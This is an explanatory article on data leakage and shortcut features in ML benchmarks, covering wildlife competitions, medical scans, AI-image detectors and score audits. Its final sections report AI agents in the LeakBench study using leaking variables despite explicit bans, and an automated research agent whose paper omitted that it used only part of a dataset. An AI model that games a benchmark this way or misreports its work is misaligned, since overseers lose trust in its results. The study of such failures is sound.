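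Zindi confirmed the second use the next day. *Action Required* (meganomaly, 2026) said that entrants could raise their scores significantly by combining coordinates with outside records of where species occur. Anyone who might have done so had until the following evening to withdraw the affected submissions or send in their code. The announcement said only that some submissions "may be benefiting", so it established that the method worked but did not identify who had used it. On 29 April one entrant admitted using GBIF, the Atlas of Living Australia and distances calculated from coordinates, and asked Zindi to remove all their submissions.

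Zindi also clarified that the ban covered anything derived from coordinates, such as distances, clusters and grid cells. Koleshjr (2026) repeated this in *Clarification You Might Have Missed*, and MICADEE replied that the ruling had meant redoing both the data extraction and the modelling. Two new versions scored 0.9450 and 0.9439, only slightly below the earlier 0.9475.

In a later ruling, *Rule Clarification on Climate Data & Pseudo-Labeling* (2026), meganomaly allowed pseudo-labeling (training on a model's predictions for the test inputs) only if the predictions came from a model that followed the rules. Without this condition, an entrant could look up the frogs, train a second model on the results using only climate data, and submit code for the second model that appeared to comply.

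The competition closed on 24 May, and three days later AJoel (2026), in *URGENT*, reminded the top ten to submit their code for review. Zindi still listed the competition as under review on 11 June, so the public record up to then does not establish how many of the leading entries were legitimate. Zindi reserves the right to disqualify entries that use data leaks. It enforced a similar restriction in another competition, where it barred a feature called "damage" partway through and disqualified people whose code used it. However, reviewing only ten entries cannot correct the rest of the ranking.

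The scores of 0.92 to 0.95 are also an unreliable measure of how well climate predicts frogs. MICADEE validated the models using random folds with the same balance of labels, so neighbouring sites could be split between the training and test folds. These sites have almost the same climate, and a dozen climate values can identify an area nearly as well as its coordinates. A model can therefore learn where the frog records are without being given coordinates. Only a spatial hold-out would show how much the scores depend on this.

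### Radar angles of ships and icebergs

The incidence angle in the Statoil iceberg competition was harder to judge, because the organisers supplied it as a legitimate input. Statoil, a Norwegian energy company now called Equinor, and the Canadian research organisation C-CORE ran the competition on the contest platform Kaggle in the winter of 2017–18. Entrants had to decide whether a small satellite radar image showed a ship or an iceberg. They were also given the incidence angle, which is the angle at which the radar beam met the surface. It affects how bright the sea and the objects on it appear, so there was a good physical reason to include it.

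The training set had 1,604 images and the test set had 8,424. The organisers had generated 4,999 of the test images by machine to discourage people from labelling the images by hand, but people could still infer labels from the angle.

Austin and Wang (2018) found the problem by plotting the angle against the label, as they described in *Winning solution to Kaggle's ship vs Iceberg competition*. They saw dense clusters that alternated between ships and icebergs, a pattern that a smooth physical effect would be unlikely to produce. In PyImageSearch's *An interview with David Austin* (2018), Austin said the most important step in their work was the up-front analysis in which they found the signal.

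Austin and Wang's results show roughly how much the angle helped. Predictions were scored by log loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the correct class. Lower is better, and e raised to the power of minus the log loss gives a typical value of p. Their best single image model had a log loss of 0.18 (a typical p of 0.84), and a large combination of models reached 0.14 (0.87). The diagram of their full solution then shows 0.10 and 0.082 (0.92), apparently for the two later stages, in which they trained separate models on a group of images and adjusted predictions by angle. Some of this gain came from other adjustments, such as limiting extreme probabilities, so the angle accounts for at most the fall from 0.14 to 0.082.

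Other teams knew about the clusters because someone had published code that used them. mlampros (2018), who finished 24th out of 3,343, explained a simple way to exploit them in *Statoil / C-CORE Iceberg Classifier Competition*. For each real test image, mlampros looked for training images with the same angle and moved the prediction towards their label. The shift was moderate because log loss heavily penalises confident mistakes. The adjusted submission had a similar log loss on the public and final leaderboards, and mlampros concluded that training and test images with the same angle also had the same label.

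Nobody has confirmed why the angles formed clusters. A reader of the PyImageSearch interview suggested that the ships came from a shipping lane in the Davis Strait, which the satellite imaged from a narrow range of angles, and the icebergs from elsewhere. Another reader defended the signal, saying it existed because the icebergs were there. That would justify using the angles only if the same ones separated ships from icebergs in new satellite passes. The angle depends on where an object lies relative to the satellite's path, so a ship and an iceberg side by side would have nearly the same angle.

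The organisers let the results stand, and C-CORE (2018) announced four winning teams. A year later, Dodge and Howell's *Analyzing Satellite Radar Imagery with Deep Learning* described how C-CORE had used the best entries as a starting point for its own software. It credited combinations of models with raising the top entries' accuracy from about 92% to 97%, and did not mention the angle. Austin and Wang's figures suggest that the angle may have contributed to that increase. C-CORE's own combination of seven networks, trained on radar images, also improved accuracy by almost five points, so the image methods seem to have been useful.

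### Backgrounds in camera-trap pictures

A camera trap is a fixed camera that takes a picture when something moves in front of it. Pictures from one camera all show the same rocks and trees, and usually the same few species, so a model can learn to name the animal from the background. The animal is the main input, and the background is an auxiliary input in the same picture.

Beery, Van Horn and Perona made this problem widely known in 2018 with *Recognition in Terra Incognita*. They trained models on pictures from some cameras, then tested them on new pictures from those cameras and on pictures from cameras at other sites. The models made far more errors at the new sites. Learned backgrounds may not explain all of the difference, since new sites also differ in lighting, vegetation and the mix of animals. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues later included camera traps in *WILDS* (2021), a collection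 of benchmarks for testing models under changed conditions, and reserved all pictures from some cameras for testing.

Testing a model on new pictures from the same survey does not measure how well it will work at new sites. In the Hakuna Ma-Data Challenge, entrants trained on ten seasons of pictures from Snapshot Serengeti, a long-running survey in Tanzania. DrivenData's *Meet the winners of the Hakuna Ma-Data Challenge* reports results on a previously unreleased eleventh season. The winners identified empty sequences with 97% accuracy, where calling every sequence empty would have scored 71%, and named the species in the other sequences with 86% accuracy. These figures are relevant to a park that wants to process next year's pictures from the same survey, but a park that has just bought its first cameras should expect lower accuracy.

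In a Kaggle competition on identifying fish in pictures from fishing boats, a standard network could reach about 99% accuracy on the training images but did much worse on the leaderboard, according to *What I’ve learned from Kaggle’s fisheries competition*. Entrants suspected a leak. The boat is an obvious candidate, because a fixed camera shows the same deck in every picture and a boat may catch mostly one species, but the low leaderboard score alone does not identify the cause.

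### Survey effort

Species maps have a similar problem because volunteers' records cluster near roads, where people spend more time looking. The effect of this uneven survey effort depends on how the dataset builder draws the pseudo-absences, also called background points.

Let s(x) be how common a species is at place x, e(x) the survey effort there, and b(x) the density of background points. The density of presence records is proportional to s(x) × e(x), if observers are equally good at finding the species everywhere. A classifier that learns to separate presence records from background points learns the ratio of the two densities:

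odds of presence ∝ s(x) e(x) / b(x)

When background points are spread evenly over the map, b is constant, so the model learns s × e, which combines species and effort. Any auxiliary input that predicts effort will then raise the score.

Suppose a frog is equally common near a town and far from it, the two zones have the same area, and volunteers make 90% of their visits near the town. Then 90 of 100 frog records will be near the town, compared with 50 of 100 random background points. The rule "near the town means present" correctly classifies 90% of the presences and 50% of the background points, so its AUC is (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.70. Its advantage over chance comes entirely from where the volunteers went, so its AUC would be 0.5 in a survey that visited both zones equally.

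One remedy is to use records of other species as the background. EY's 2022 frog competition did this. The code in *Predicting Litoria Fallax from climate data* (2022), for example, labels records of the target species, a small tree frog, as 1 and records of all other frogs as 0. If volunteers record the other frogs with the same pattern of effort, and these frogs are also equally common in both zones, 90 of 100 background points will be near the town. The rule's AUC then falls to (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5.

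In the formula, the background density is now e(x) × t(x), where t(x) is how common the other frogs are. Effort cancels out, which leaves s(x)/t(x). The model will therefore underrate places that suit all frogs, such as a large wetland, because other species are common there too.

The cancellation also requires that the same kind of people recorded both groups. *On the selection and effectiveness of pseudo-absences for species distribution modeling* used all species in a region as background for simplicity, while earlier studies used only species from the same biological group. Botanists and birdwatchers may visit different places, so bird records can be a poor guide to where people looked for orchids.

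This remedy is not available for a model of frogs in general, which was the task in 2026. Zindi's overview of that competition gives no source for the non-presence points. If they were random places, the climate data could have helped models recognise the mild coast where many people with phones live. The scores of 0.92 to 0.95 would then partly measure where people use FrogID.

Changing the background improves the training data, but a model can still score well on a test set of volunteer records by predicting observer effort. *GeoPlant* (2024), a benchmark of more than 10,000 plant species in Europe, therefore combines over five million volunteer and other presence records with about 90,000 standardised surveys, and uses the surveys for evaluation. *Bias Aware Benchmark for Species Distribution Modeling* (Arens, van Tiel and colleagues, 2026) adds metrics that account for observation bias.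 It also gives the real names of the species, so a botanist can check whether a predicted range makes sense.

Large hold-out areas solve only part of the problem. In *OCELOT*, van Merriënboer, Harrell and colleagues (2026) trained a model on two billion GBIF records and tested it on reserved blocks of up to 600 km. Satellite embeddings improved its score on a ranking metric by 51% over coordinates alone. With blocks that large, a model is unlikely to succeed by remembering neighbouring records. But if the test sightings inside a block also cluster along roads, an embedding that captures roads will still help predict those sightings.

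## Recorded cases in photographs and medical scans

In ecology, the leaks mostly came through inputs that someone had supplied on purpose, such as coordinates or a radar angle. In photographs and medical scans, the artefact is more often in the picture itself or in a property of its file, so developers can give a model an auxiliary input without knowing it.

### Early cases: tags, tokens and ink

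The PASCAL VOC competitions, which ended in 2012, tested how well programs could recognise objects in photographs. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) examined a classifier of a type that predates deep networks, using heat maps that show how much each pixel contributes to a prediction. In one picture, the classifier recognised a horse only because of a copyright tag. Similar tags appeared at the bottom or bottom left of about 20% of the horse pictures. Many of the remaining pictures showed horse shows, and in those the classifier relied on the hurdles.

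The organisers had collected the pictures automatically from the photo site Flickr. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), neither they nor the entrants noticed the tags for many years. The problem did not show up in the test scores because the test pictures had the tags too. Deep networks can also rely on the tags. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) generated many slightly different versions of a deep network trained on the same pictures, and the tag contributed strongly to the prediction in nearly all of them. This result covers a single picture, so it confirms that the tag could mislead a deep network but not how often it did.

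Hospital marks had a similar effect in chest X-rays. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues pooled X-rays from two American hospital systems (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, 2018). Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from one system and 1.2% of those from the other. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on both sources reached 0.931 on new X-rays from the same hospitals, but 0.815 on X-rays from a third. Another network identified the hospital more than 99.9% of the time, partly from the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image. Differences between patients may explain some of the drop at the third hospital. Later models that diagnosed COVID-19 from X-rays had the same weakness.

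Doctors tend to measure and mark the skin lesions that worry them. Narla, Kuprel and colleagues reported in 2018 that their network was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler. Winkler, Fink and colleagues tested the effect of surgical ink in a 2019 study in *JAMA Dermatology*, using pictures of 23 melanomas and 107 benign moles with and without ink beside them. A commercial network correctly classified 84.1% of the moles as benign without ink and 45.8% with it. When the team cropped out the ink, the figure rose to 97.2%. Because the moles were the same in all three versions, these results are much more direct evidence that the ink caused the false alarms than a comparison between hospitals would be.

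### How camera settings reach a model that sees only pixels

A photograph's file often records the camera model, exposure and compression settings. Most image models never receive this record, but the settings also affect the pixels. JPEG compression, for example, divides a picture into small blocks and rounds off the fine detail in each, more coarsely at lower quality. The effects remain when software opens the file. If pictures of one class are usually compressed more, these effects carry information about the class, and compression becomes an unintended auxiliary input.

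In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied whether this happens in the large datasets used to train vision encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other models to use. They began with ImageNet, whose pictures have labels such as "zebra". They measured the association between a picture's class and its JPEG settings with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). V was 0.047 in the version with 1,000 classes and 0.067 in the version with about 21,000.

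Both values are low, and part of each may be chance, because V tends to be above zero even for unrelated categories when there are many of them. Without a correction for this, chance alone would give about 0.028 for the smaller version (1.28 million images) and about 0.039 for the larger (14.2 million). The measured values exceed these, and by more in the larger version. Encoders trained on the larger version also revealed more about a picture's settings. But the two groups of encoders differed in other ways besides the correlation, including details of their training, so Stojnić and colleagues created correlations of known strength.

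Each of the 1,000 classes was assigned one of 22 combinations of JPEG settings. A training image received its class's combination with probability p, and a random one otherwise. Even at p = 100%, the settings could only narrow the choice to about 45 classes. They provided roughly 4.5 of the 10 bits needed to identify the class, so a network still had to learn something about what a class looks like to recognise it.

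As p rose, networks trained on these images became more sensitive to compression. Their accuracy on the original test images did not drop noticeably at weak correlations, but fell increasingly at strong ones. On test images compressed by the same rule as the training images, their accuracy rose. A researcher with only the second test set would have concluded that the networks were improving.

The experiment shows that the correlation causes the sensitivity, but its largest effects do not apply to ordinary ImageNet. V is roughly equal to p in this design, so ImageNet's V of 0.047 corresponds to a p of about 5%, well within the range where accuracy barely changed.

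The effect is still measurable in a standard network trained on unmodified ImageNet. Stojnić and colleagues twice classified each test image by its most similar training images. In the first run, images of the correct class had the same JPEG settings as the test image, and all the others had different settings. The second run reversed this. Accuracy differed by 2.7 percentage points between the two runs, and by 4.2 points in the same test with resizing. A simple classifier given the network's output could also identify which of six JPEG settings an image had with 37.3% accuracy, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Extra blurring and colour changes during training, combined with an added layer that suppresses traces of these settings, reduced the two differences to 0.3 and 0.7 points but lowered ordinary accuracy from 78.2% to 76.5%.

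Different settings leave related traces. Networks trained with the artificial JPEG correlation also revealed more about how much an image had been resized and the camera's maker. A benchmark builder who finds one setting harmless therefore can't assume that the others don't affect the network.

For camera settings, the team used LAION, a collection of captioned web images. About 40 million of its images still had camera records, and software sorted their captions into 6,238 topics. Football pictures, for instance, were taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. The team drew three subsets of 6.4 million images each, in which V between topic and camera settings was 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396. Camera settings consistently interfered most with the encoders trained on the most correlated subset, which were also the worst at recognising content. The evidence is somewhat weaker than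 for JPEG, because the team selected different images for each subset instead of altering the same ones.

Photographers use long lenses for football because the players are far away, so the link between the two exists outside the dataset. The link between an image's class and its JPEG quality in ImageNet is more likely to be leakage, because it probably depends on which websites the pictures came from.

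### Detectors of AI-generated images

Most image classifiers can ignore compression and still work, but detectors of AI-generated images are less able to, because only faint traces in the pixels distinguish a good fake from a photograph. Stojnić and colleagues found that the networks they had made sensitive to compression detected generated images better than the ordinary network did. A detector that relies on faint traces will also pick up those left by the file format, as in GenImage, where the photographs are JPEGs and the fakes are PNGs.

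Grommelt and colleagues, who demonstrated that fault, also measured how detection accuracy changes when the training files match in JPEG compression. GenImage pairs photographs from ImageNet with images from eight generators. Researchers usually train a detector on one generator and test it on all eight. Grommelt's team retrained a standard network on photographs with a JPEG quality of 96 and generated images compressed to the same quality. On test images compressed to quality 95, average accuracy was 53.9% with the original training files and 67.2% with the matched ones. At quality 60, the figures were 50.6% and 55.1%. One detector trained on the original files classified every generated image as natural after compression to quality 95.

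The team then also matched image size, using only generators with 512 × 512-pixel images and photographs of about that size. Average accuracy across all eight generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for the standard network, and from 74.1% to 85.8% for a newer design. Removing a shortcut raised the benchmark score even though the training set had shrunk by more than three quarters. However, detectors trained on Stable Diffusion lost about 7 points on images from Wukong, another generator with the same output size, so some of their earlier success on Wukong probably came from image size.

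It is less clear why matching the format should help with other generators, since images from all of them had the PNG cue. Grommelt and colleagues offer two explanations but tested neither. Without the cue, a detector may have to learn traces that more generators share. Alternatively, generators trained on JPEGs may each imitate compression differently, in which case the old detectors had learned to distinguish real compression from one generator's imitation.

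Several published detectors do badly on GenImage once the formats match. Chen, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable*, compressed GenImage's generated images to quality 96 and tested detectors as released. SAFE scored 50.3%, NPR 51.5% and AIDE 61.2%, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. The paper's own detector, trained on closely matched pairs, scored 95.5%, so the compression had not destroyed all the evidence, though it may have destroyed the traces that SAFE and NPR use.

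In *BIAS-ID*, Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026) distinguish such damage from reliance on the format by comparing how compression changes a detector's scores for the two classes. If compression merely hides the evidence, the detector becomes less certain about both classes, and their scores move towards each other. If the detector has learned the format, both scores move in the same direction. The researchers trained a detector on 800 compressed photographs and 800 uncompressed generated images, then compressed new images of both classes to various degrees. The probability it assigned to "generated" fell by an average of 0.49 for photographs and 0.57 for generated images. For a detector trained with random compression of both classes, the changes were only +0.08 and −0.03. In their tests of AIDE, both scores also moved in the same direction. On one pair of datasets its accuracy improved with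 compression, so a conventional robustness test would not have revealed the fault.

Some detectors were never trained to separate photographs from generated images, so they could not have learned to associate file format with the labels. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, compared several such methods on 1,500 GenImage images before and after saving them all as JPEGs of quality 95. No AUC changed by more than 0.01, but the format mismatch did affect conclusions about robustness. On the original files, one method's AUC rose from 0.740 to 0.762 under heavy compression, suggesting that compression helped. Once the formats matched, the rise was half as large, and almost all of it came from a single generator.

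### A benchmark that image width can solve

The newest follow-up concerns Chameleon, a benchmark of web images introduced as a harder test. Most of its files in both classes are JPEGs of quality 75, so the format reveals little about the label. But Pandey (2026), in *Déjà VAE*, found that all 14,863 real images are exactly 500 pixels wide, compared with 1 of the 11,170 generated ones. Labeling images of that width as real and all others as generated would therefore produce only one error in the whole benchmark. The real images may be saved previews rather than the originals. The benchmark is described as containing images from 720p to 4K, but no real image has a short side of 720 pixels or more.

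To test whether detectors used the width, Pandey cropped and resized each generated image to the dimensions of a randomly chosen real one, and saved it with the same JPEG settings. This extra processing can hide the generator's traces, so Pandey also made a control version in which the generated images were resized and compressed to the same degree but kept their own shapes. The scores below are the percentages of generated images that each detector caught when set to wrongly flag 5% of real ones.

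| Detector | Original | Sizes matched | Loss from processing | Loss from matching the shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLBR | 84.0 | 75.8 | 5.8 | 2.4 |
| Déjà VAE-P | 49.2 | 37.6 | 11.0 | under 1 |
| RIGID | 29.5 | 15.0 | 10.9 | 3.6 |

Without the control, a reader might have attributed all of RIGID's 14.5-point loss to the width. These detectors crop or resize every image to a fixed square before analysing it, so the original width could affect their results only through resizing. A detector that reads the dimensions directly could get a nearly perfect score. The last column may overstate the effect of the width, because matching the shape also removed part of each picture.

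The method used to match image sizes can also change how detectors rank. In Synthbuster, another benchmark, the photographs are much larger than the generated images. When Pandey shrank the photographs to match, the detector Déjà VAE-I caught 4.4 percentage points more generated images than SimLBR, but when Pandey cropped them instead, it caught 9.7 points fewer than SimLBR.

Image files with the same format and dimensions can still reveal their labels through their compression settings. In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on 2,000 faces, all JPEGs of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. After a reviewer asked about compression, they examined the quantisation tables, the part of a JPEG header that sets how coarsely the software rounds each kind of detail. The first 250 real faces all had one table, and the first 250 generated faces all had another. The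 best detector's AUC was 0.996 on this collection but 0.456 on 80 screenshots from another source, which is indistinguishable from chance in so small a sample. The loss of the compression cue could explain the drop, but so could the change of subject and generator. Singh and colleagues did not compress both classes of faces identically and score them again, which would have separated these explanations.

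Some 2026 papers still use different file formats for real and generated images. In *TextRich* (2026), a benchmark of pictures containing text, the generated images are PNGs and some of the real ones are JPEGs. After JPEG compression, the NPR detector identified almost none of the generated images. *A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2026) kept the mismatch in its main experiments, but its detector still performed well when retrained on PNGs alone. The dataset in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) avoids the mismatch because its builders saved every image as a JPEG with the same quantisation tables.

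### Matching the test to the artefact

A copyright tag, a ruler or a metal token is visible and occupies one part of the picture, so a heat map can highlight it. Researchers can then cover it, or add it to other pictures, to test whether it changes the prediction. People can still miss such marks, as they did for years with the tags on a fifth of the horse pictures.

People cannot see most differences in compression, and a heat map is unlikely to reveal them because the traces cover the whole picture. A builder can compress or resize the images of both classes and check whether the predictions for both shift in the same direction. Another option is to train a simple classifier to recover the image-processing settings from the model's internal features, but success would show only that the features contain this information, not that the predictions depend on it.

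Checking file headers is the quickest way to test for differences in width, file type and quantisation tables, as in audits of mammograms and brain scans. This check can flag a problem with a benchmark even when no current detector uses the artefact, as in Chameleon. It can also miss compression traces in the pixels themselves. Stojnić and colleagues trained a network on generated pictures of the ImageNet classes, all saved with the same JPEG settings, so the settings carried no information about the class. The network was still about as sensitive to compression as one trained on real photographs, possibly because the generator had copied the compression traces in its own training pictures.

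## Warning signs in the scores, and why searching for the best score finds the leak

A file header or a list of row numbers can expose a leak quickly, but a reviewer often has only a paper and its scores. Five patterns in the scores are good reasons to ask for the data, though none proves a leak, because each can also occur on a sound benchmark.

### Results that call for an audit

One warning sign is a score higher than label errors should allow. If a random 5% of the labels in a two-class test set are wrong, a model that classifies every example correctly will score 95%. A model that scores 98% must be reproducing some of the wrong labels, as the row-order rule did in the competition on plastic-covered farmland.

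Agreement between human labellers is a less reliable limit. Suppose each labeller is right 90% of the time and makes mistakes independently. Two labellers then agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of examples. A perfect model would match a single labeller's answers 90% of the time and the majority vote of three labellers 97.2% of the time (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1), so it would beat human agreement without any leak. Labellers may also share a habit, such as marking every distant brown bird as a sparrow. A model can learn that habit from the training labels and score even higher than the limit calculated for independent mistakes.

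Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, treated a score above the limit as a warning sign. They gave an invented task, classifying strings of coloured shapes, to AI systems that carry out whole research projects, and secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. In 20 runs of one system, Agent Laboratory, only one result exceeded the limit, scoring 71% when the limit was 70%. The code showed that the system had used only part of the dataset, which the paper it wrote did not mention. The standard error is about half a percentage point on all 10,000 test examples, but it would be two points on a subset of 500, and luck could then easily explain the result.

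A second reason to audit a benchmark is that a tiny model matches a large one. In the constructed example of 1,000 sites, the rule "sharp means present" scored 95%, and no large network could do much better. But small models also do well without a leak when the real relationship is simple or there is little training data. In *LeakBench*, for example, Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) predicted deaths in hospital and measured AUPRC, which averages precision over all levels of recall. A logistic regression with no leaking variables scored 0.33, while a model they had built by hand as the expert standard scored 0.25.

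Sudden jumps on a leaderboard also deserve attention, especially if some entries score far above the rest, as in the frog competition. A good idea can produce the same gap, and the idea spreads fast once someone publishes code. The reviewer can ask what changed between a team's last entry before the jump and its first one after.

Another sign is a large gain from an input that should add little, such as a record number. The input may instead be a legitimate stand-in for something useful, as a date is for the season, or the gain may come from using a different model, as it may have in SatBird. It is best to write down the expected gain before running the comparison, because almost any result seems plausible afterwards.

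Some metrics can make such a gain look small. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients die, and a model ranks 40 survivors as most likely to die, followed by the 20 who died and then the other 940 survivors. Its AUC is 940/980 = 0.96, but its AUPRC is 0.20. A leak that moved the 20 who died to the top would raise AUC by 0.04 and AUPRC by 0.80. On MIMIC-IV, a database of 430,731 American hospital admissions, Bao and colleagues found that leaking variables raised AUC by 0.07 and AUPRC by 0.38. A reviewer who saw only the AUC might have mistaken the gain for ordinary progress.

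The last pattern is a good test score followed by poor results on outside data. This can happen without a leak, because a new site may be different. When Bao and colleagues tested two leak-free models on a new hospital in their synthetic data, AUC fell to 0.53 and 0.49 among patients whose diagnosis codes had not appeared in training. They had generated these patients so that the available variables carried no information about who would die. In 12 real hospitals, AUC for patients with unfamiliar codes stayed between 0.84 and 0.96, so a new site does not always cause such a large drop.

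### How much different leaks raise a score

To judge whether a gain is suspicious, a reviewer needs to know how much leaks tend to inflate scores. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured this in 29 experiments on 2,047 tabular datasets with two classes. The median dataset had about 1,900 rows and 18 features. In the core experiments, Roth ran a correct procedure on each dataset and then ran it again with a deliberate fault, keeping the random seed and the five cross-validation folds the same. The inflation is the AUC with the fault minus the AUC without it. Roth formed hypotheses on half of the datasets, and the effects recurred in the other half.

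| Fault | Average rise in AUC |
|---|---|
| Scaling the inputs with test rows included | 0.000 |
| Selecting features before splitting, with few features per row | 0.001 |
| Selecting features before splitting, with more than one feature per ten rows | 0.018 |
| Using test data to decide when to stop training | 0.008 |
| Choosing an algorithm by its test score | 0.013 |
| Copying 10% of test rows into training, for flexible models | 0.013 to 0.026 |
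| Replacing each category with its average label, test rows included | 0.021 |
| Splitting at random when the data change over time (14 datasets) | 0.023 |
| Keeping the best of 10 model configurations on the test set | 0.040 |
| Keeping the best of 10 random seeds | 0.045 or 0.016 |

For comparison, a random forest's AUC typically varies by about 0.003 when only the seed changes. Roth gives two figures for the best of 10 seeds, from separate experiments, and does not reconcile them. The smaller figure is for random forests. Logistic regression gives the same model with every seed, so choosing the best seed doesn't improve its score.

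Only part of the 0.040 for configurations is inflation, because Roth compared the winner with a random configuration, and the winner is often truly better. Roth attributes about 90% of the gain at the median dataset size to luck, using the larger seed figure to measure luck. With the smaller figure, the share would be nearer 40%.

Luck raises scores much more on small datasets. Keeping the best of 10 seeds raised AUC by 0.137 with 50 rows, 0.059 with 2,000 rows and 0.007 with 5,000. The last drop is steeper than Roth's explanation predicts, since an effect proportional to 1/√n would still be about 0.037 at 5,000 rows. The figures for larger sizes come from a different group of datasets, which may explain some of the difference.

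Sharma found a similar order on eight datasets. Scaling and filling gaps with medians had almost no effect, while replacing sparse categories with their average label had the largest effect, because each record's own label makes up 1/m of the average in a category with m records. If an observer submitted only one checklist, the average for that observer would be the checklist's own label, and the model would receive it as an input.

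None of these figures measures a leak through an auxiliary input. Roth left out features that only domain knowledge would rule out, along with images, text and informative gaps in the data. Leaks of that kind can be far larger, as in the mammogram collection where a serial number alone reached an AUC of 0.993. The table is more useful for judging small gains. On a dataset of 2,000 rows, trying ten versions may be enough to explain a lead of 0.03, but a lead of 0.2 needs another explanation.

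### Why a search selects the leak

Most research involves trying many versions of a model and keeping the best. The score of version v on a benchmark is roughly

score(v) = quality(v) + leak(v) + luck(v)

where quality is what would carry over to real use, and leak is what the version gains from the artefact. The search depends only on the sum, so it can favour a version that uses the artefact even if nobody intends that.

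Suppose two versions of a bird model recognise habitat equally well, but the image processing in one preserves a tint that raises its AUC by 0.02. If chance adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each version's score, the version that uses the tint scores higher 76% of the time. With 25 times as many test examples, the standard deviation falls to 0.004 and that version scores higher 99.98% of the time. A larger test set therefore makes a search for the best score less likely to choose a version because of a lucky seed, but more likely to choose the one that uses the leak.

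Selecting a model on a validation set does not help either, because the validation set has the same tint. Other teams may then build on the version that relies on the leak, as C-CORE built on the best entries in the iceberg competition.

### LeakBench: a search with known leaks

Bao and colleagues tested this directly by putting known leaks among a model's inputs. The task was to predict, at admission, whether a patient would die in hospital. They generated synthetic records from several hospitals, with a death rate of about 8%. The leaked variables were length of stay, procedures, and complications that began after admission. All three appear in the finished record, but the admitting doctor does not have them.

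The simplest search was forward selection, which starts with no variables and repeatedly adds the one that most improves the validation score. It chose all three leaking variables in each of 10 runs with different seeds, adding the first at step 2.8 on average. When Bao's team changed the target from AUC to AUPRC, the search again chose all three in all 10 runs, adding the first at step 2.6 on average. The search used no language model, so optimizing the score was enough to select the leaking variables.

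To measure how much the leaks raised the scores, the team refitted each pipeline without the leaking variables. The table compares the apparent AUPRC with the leakage-free AUPRC. The "naive" and "weighted" pipelines both used every variable, but the weighted one gave extra weight to deaths.

| Model on synthetic data | Apparent AUPRC | Leakage-free AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Weighted | 0.42 | 0.25 |
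| Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Hand-built expert | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A leaderboard of apparent scores would put the naive model first and logistic regression third. Without the leaks, logistic regression leads, so the leaks changed the ranking as well as the scores.

The team set the size of the gap in the synthetic data to match their earlier mortality study, in which leaks raised AUPRC from 0.242 to 0.444, so it is not independent evidence. The real data are more informative, because forward selection also chose leaking variables on MIMIC-IV, where the prediction time was 24 hours after admission, and on 1.79 million admissions to 12 Chinese hospitals. On the Chinese records, a language model that wrote its own code reached an apparent AUPRC of 0.28 and a leakage-free AUPRC of 0.14. The team decided which variables counted as leaks based on when hospitals record them, and no outside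 clinicians have reviewed those decisions.

### What language models did with the same choice

Bao and colleagues also gave the synthetic task to AI agents, which were language models that could inspect the data with code and then choose the inputs. In August 2026 they ran two older models ten times under each of four conditions. The table gives the number of runs in which the agent used a leaking variable.

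| Instruction | DeepSeek-chat | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise AUC | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Also predict at admission and use no later information | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Also expect a check for leakage | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Revise after feedback from an automatic checker | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The agents in the first row broke no stated rule, because nobody had told them when the prediction would take place. Using length of stay after an explicit ban is a more serious failure, but how it happened is unknown because the raw logs of the August runs no longer exist. In September the team repeated the first two conditions with DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and GPT-6 Astra. Both used leaking variables in all ten runs without the ban and in none with it. A separate chat run with Claude Fable 5.1 avoided the leaks in both conditions. Ten runs without leaks are still compatible with a true leakage rate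 of up to 31%.

A sentence about the prediction time therefore made most of the difference for the two newer models run in September. A benchmark builder can write such a sentence for every auxiliary input, stating when and from what source a real user would obtain that input.

The checker uses such a record to look up when each variable becomes available, and it rejects any variable of unknown origin, including one that an agent has computed from others. When the team gave the leaking columns harmless names, forward selection still chose them and the checker still caught them in all 10 runs. A filter based on a list of suspicious names went from catching 10 of 10 to catching none. A simple program that deletes whatever the checker flags and refits the model also removed the leaks, without using a language model.

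This method can miss leaks in images. Satellite images taken before the survey would pass because their dates are acceptable, even if the team had processed the images for presences and absences differently. The checker also relies on people to declare each variable's origin correctly.

### AI agents in ordinary research

Bao's team planted the leaks in its synthetic data, but an automated search in *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) found two accidental ones. A language model proposed features to predict how well a workflow, a program that chains several model calls, would score. One early proposal was the number of the round in which AFlow, a search method, had created the workflow. Later rounds start from higher-scoring workflows, so the round number predicts a workflow's score without describing its design.

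Another proposal was the average training score for each group of similar cases, which gave a spuriously high R². These averages came from the training rows, so a check for test labels in the inputs might not have flagged them. They were illegitimate because the project's aim was to learn which designs work, and a past average can predict a score without any information about the design. Before finalising its conclusions, the team hid the round number from the search and banned every statistic computed from the scores.

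There is little evidence on how often this happens. SnipVote's *Agentic data science solutions often contain methodological failures* (2026) consists of two AI-written summaries of a study of 220 data-science tasks. According to both, most solutions by AI agents had at least one methodological failure, such as leakage or improper validation, even with stronger models. One adds that leakage was associated with higher reported accuracy. Neither gives a separate rate for leakage.

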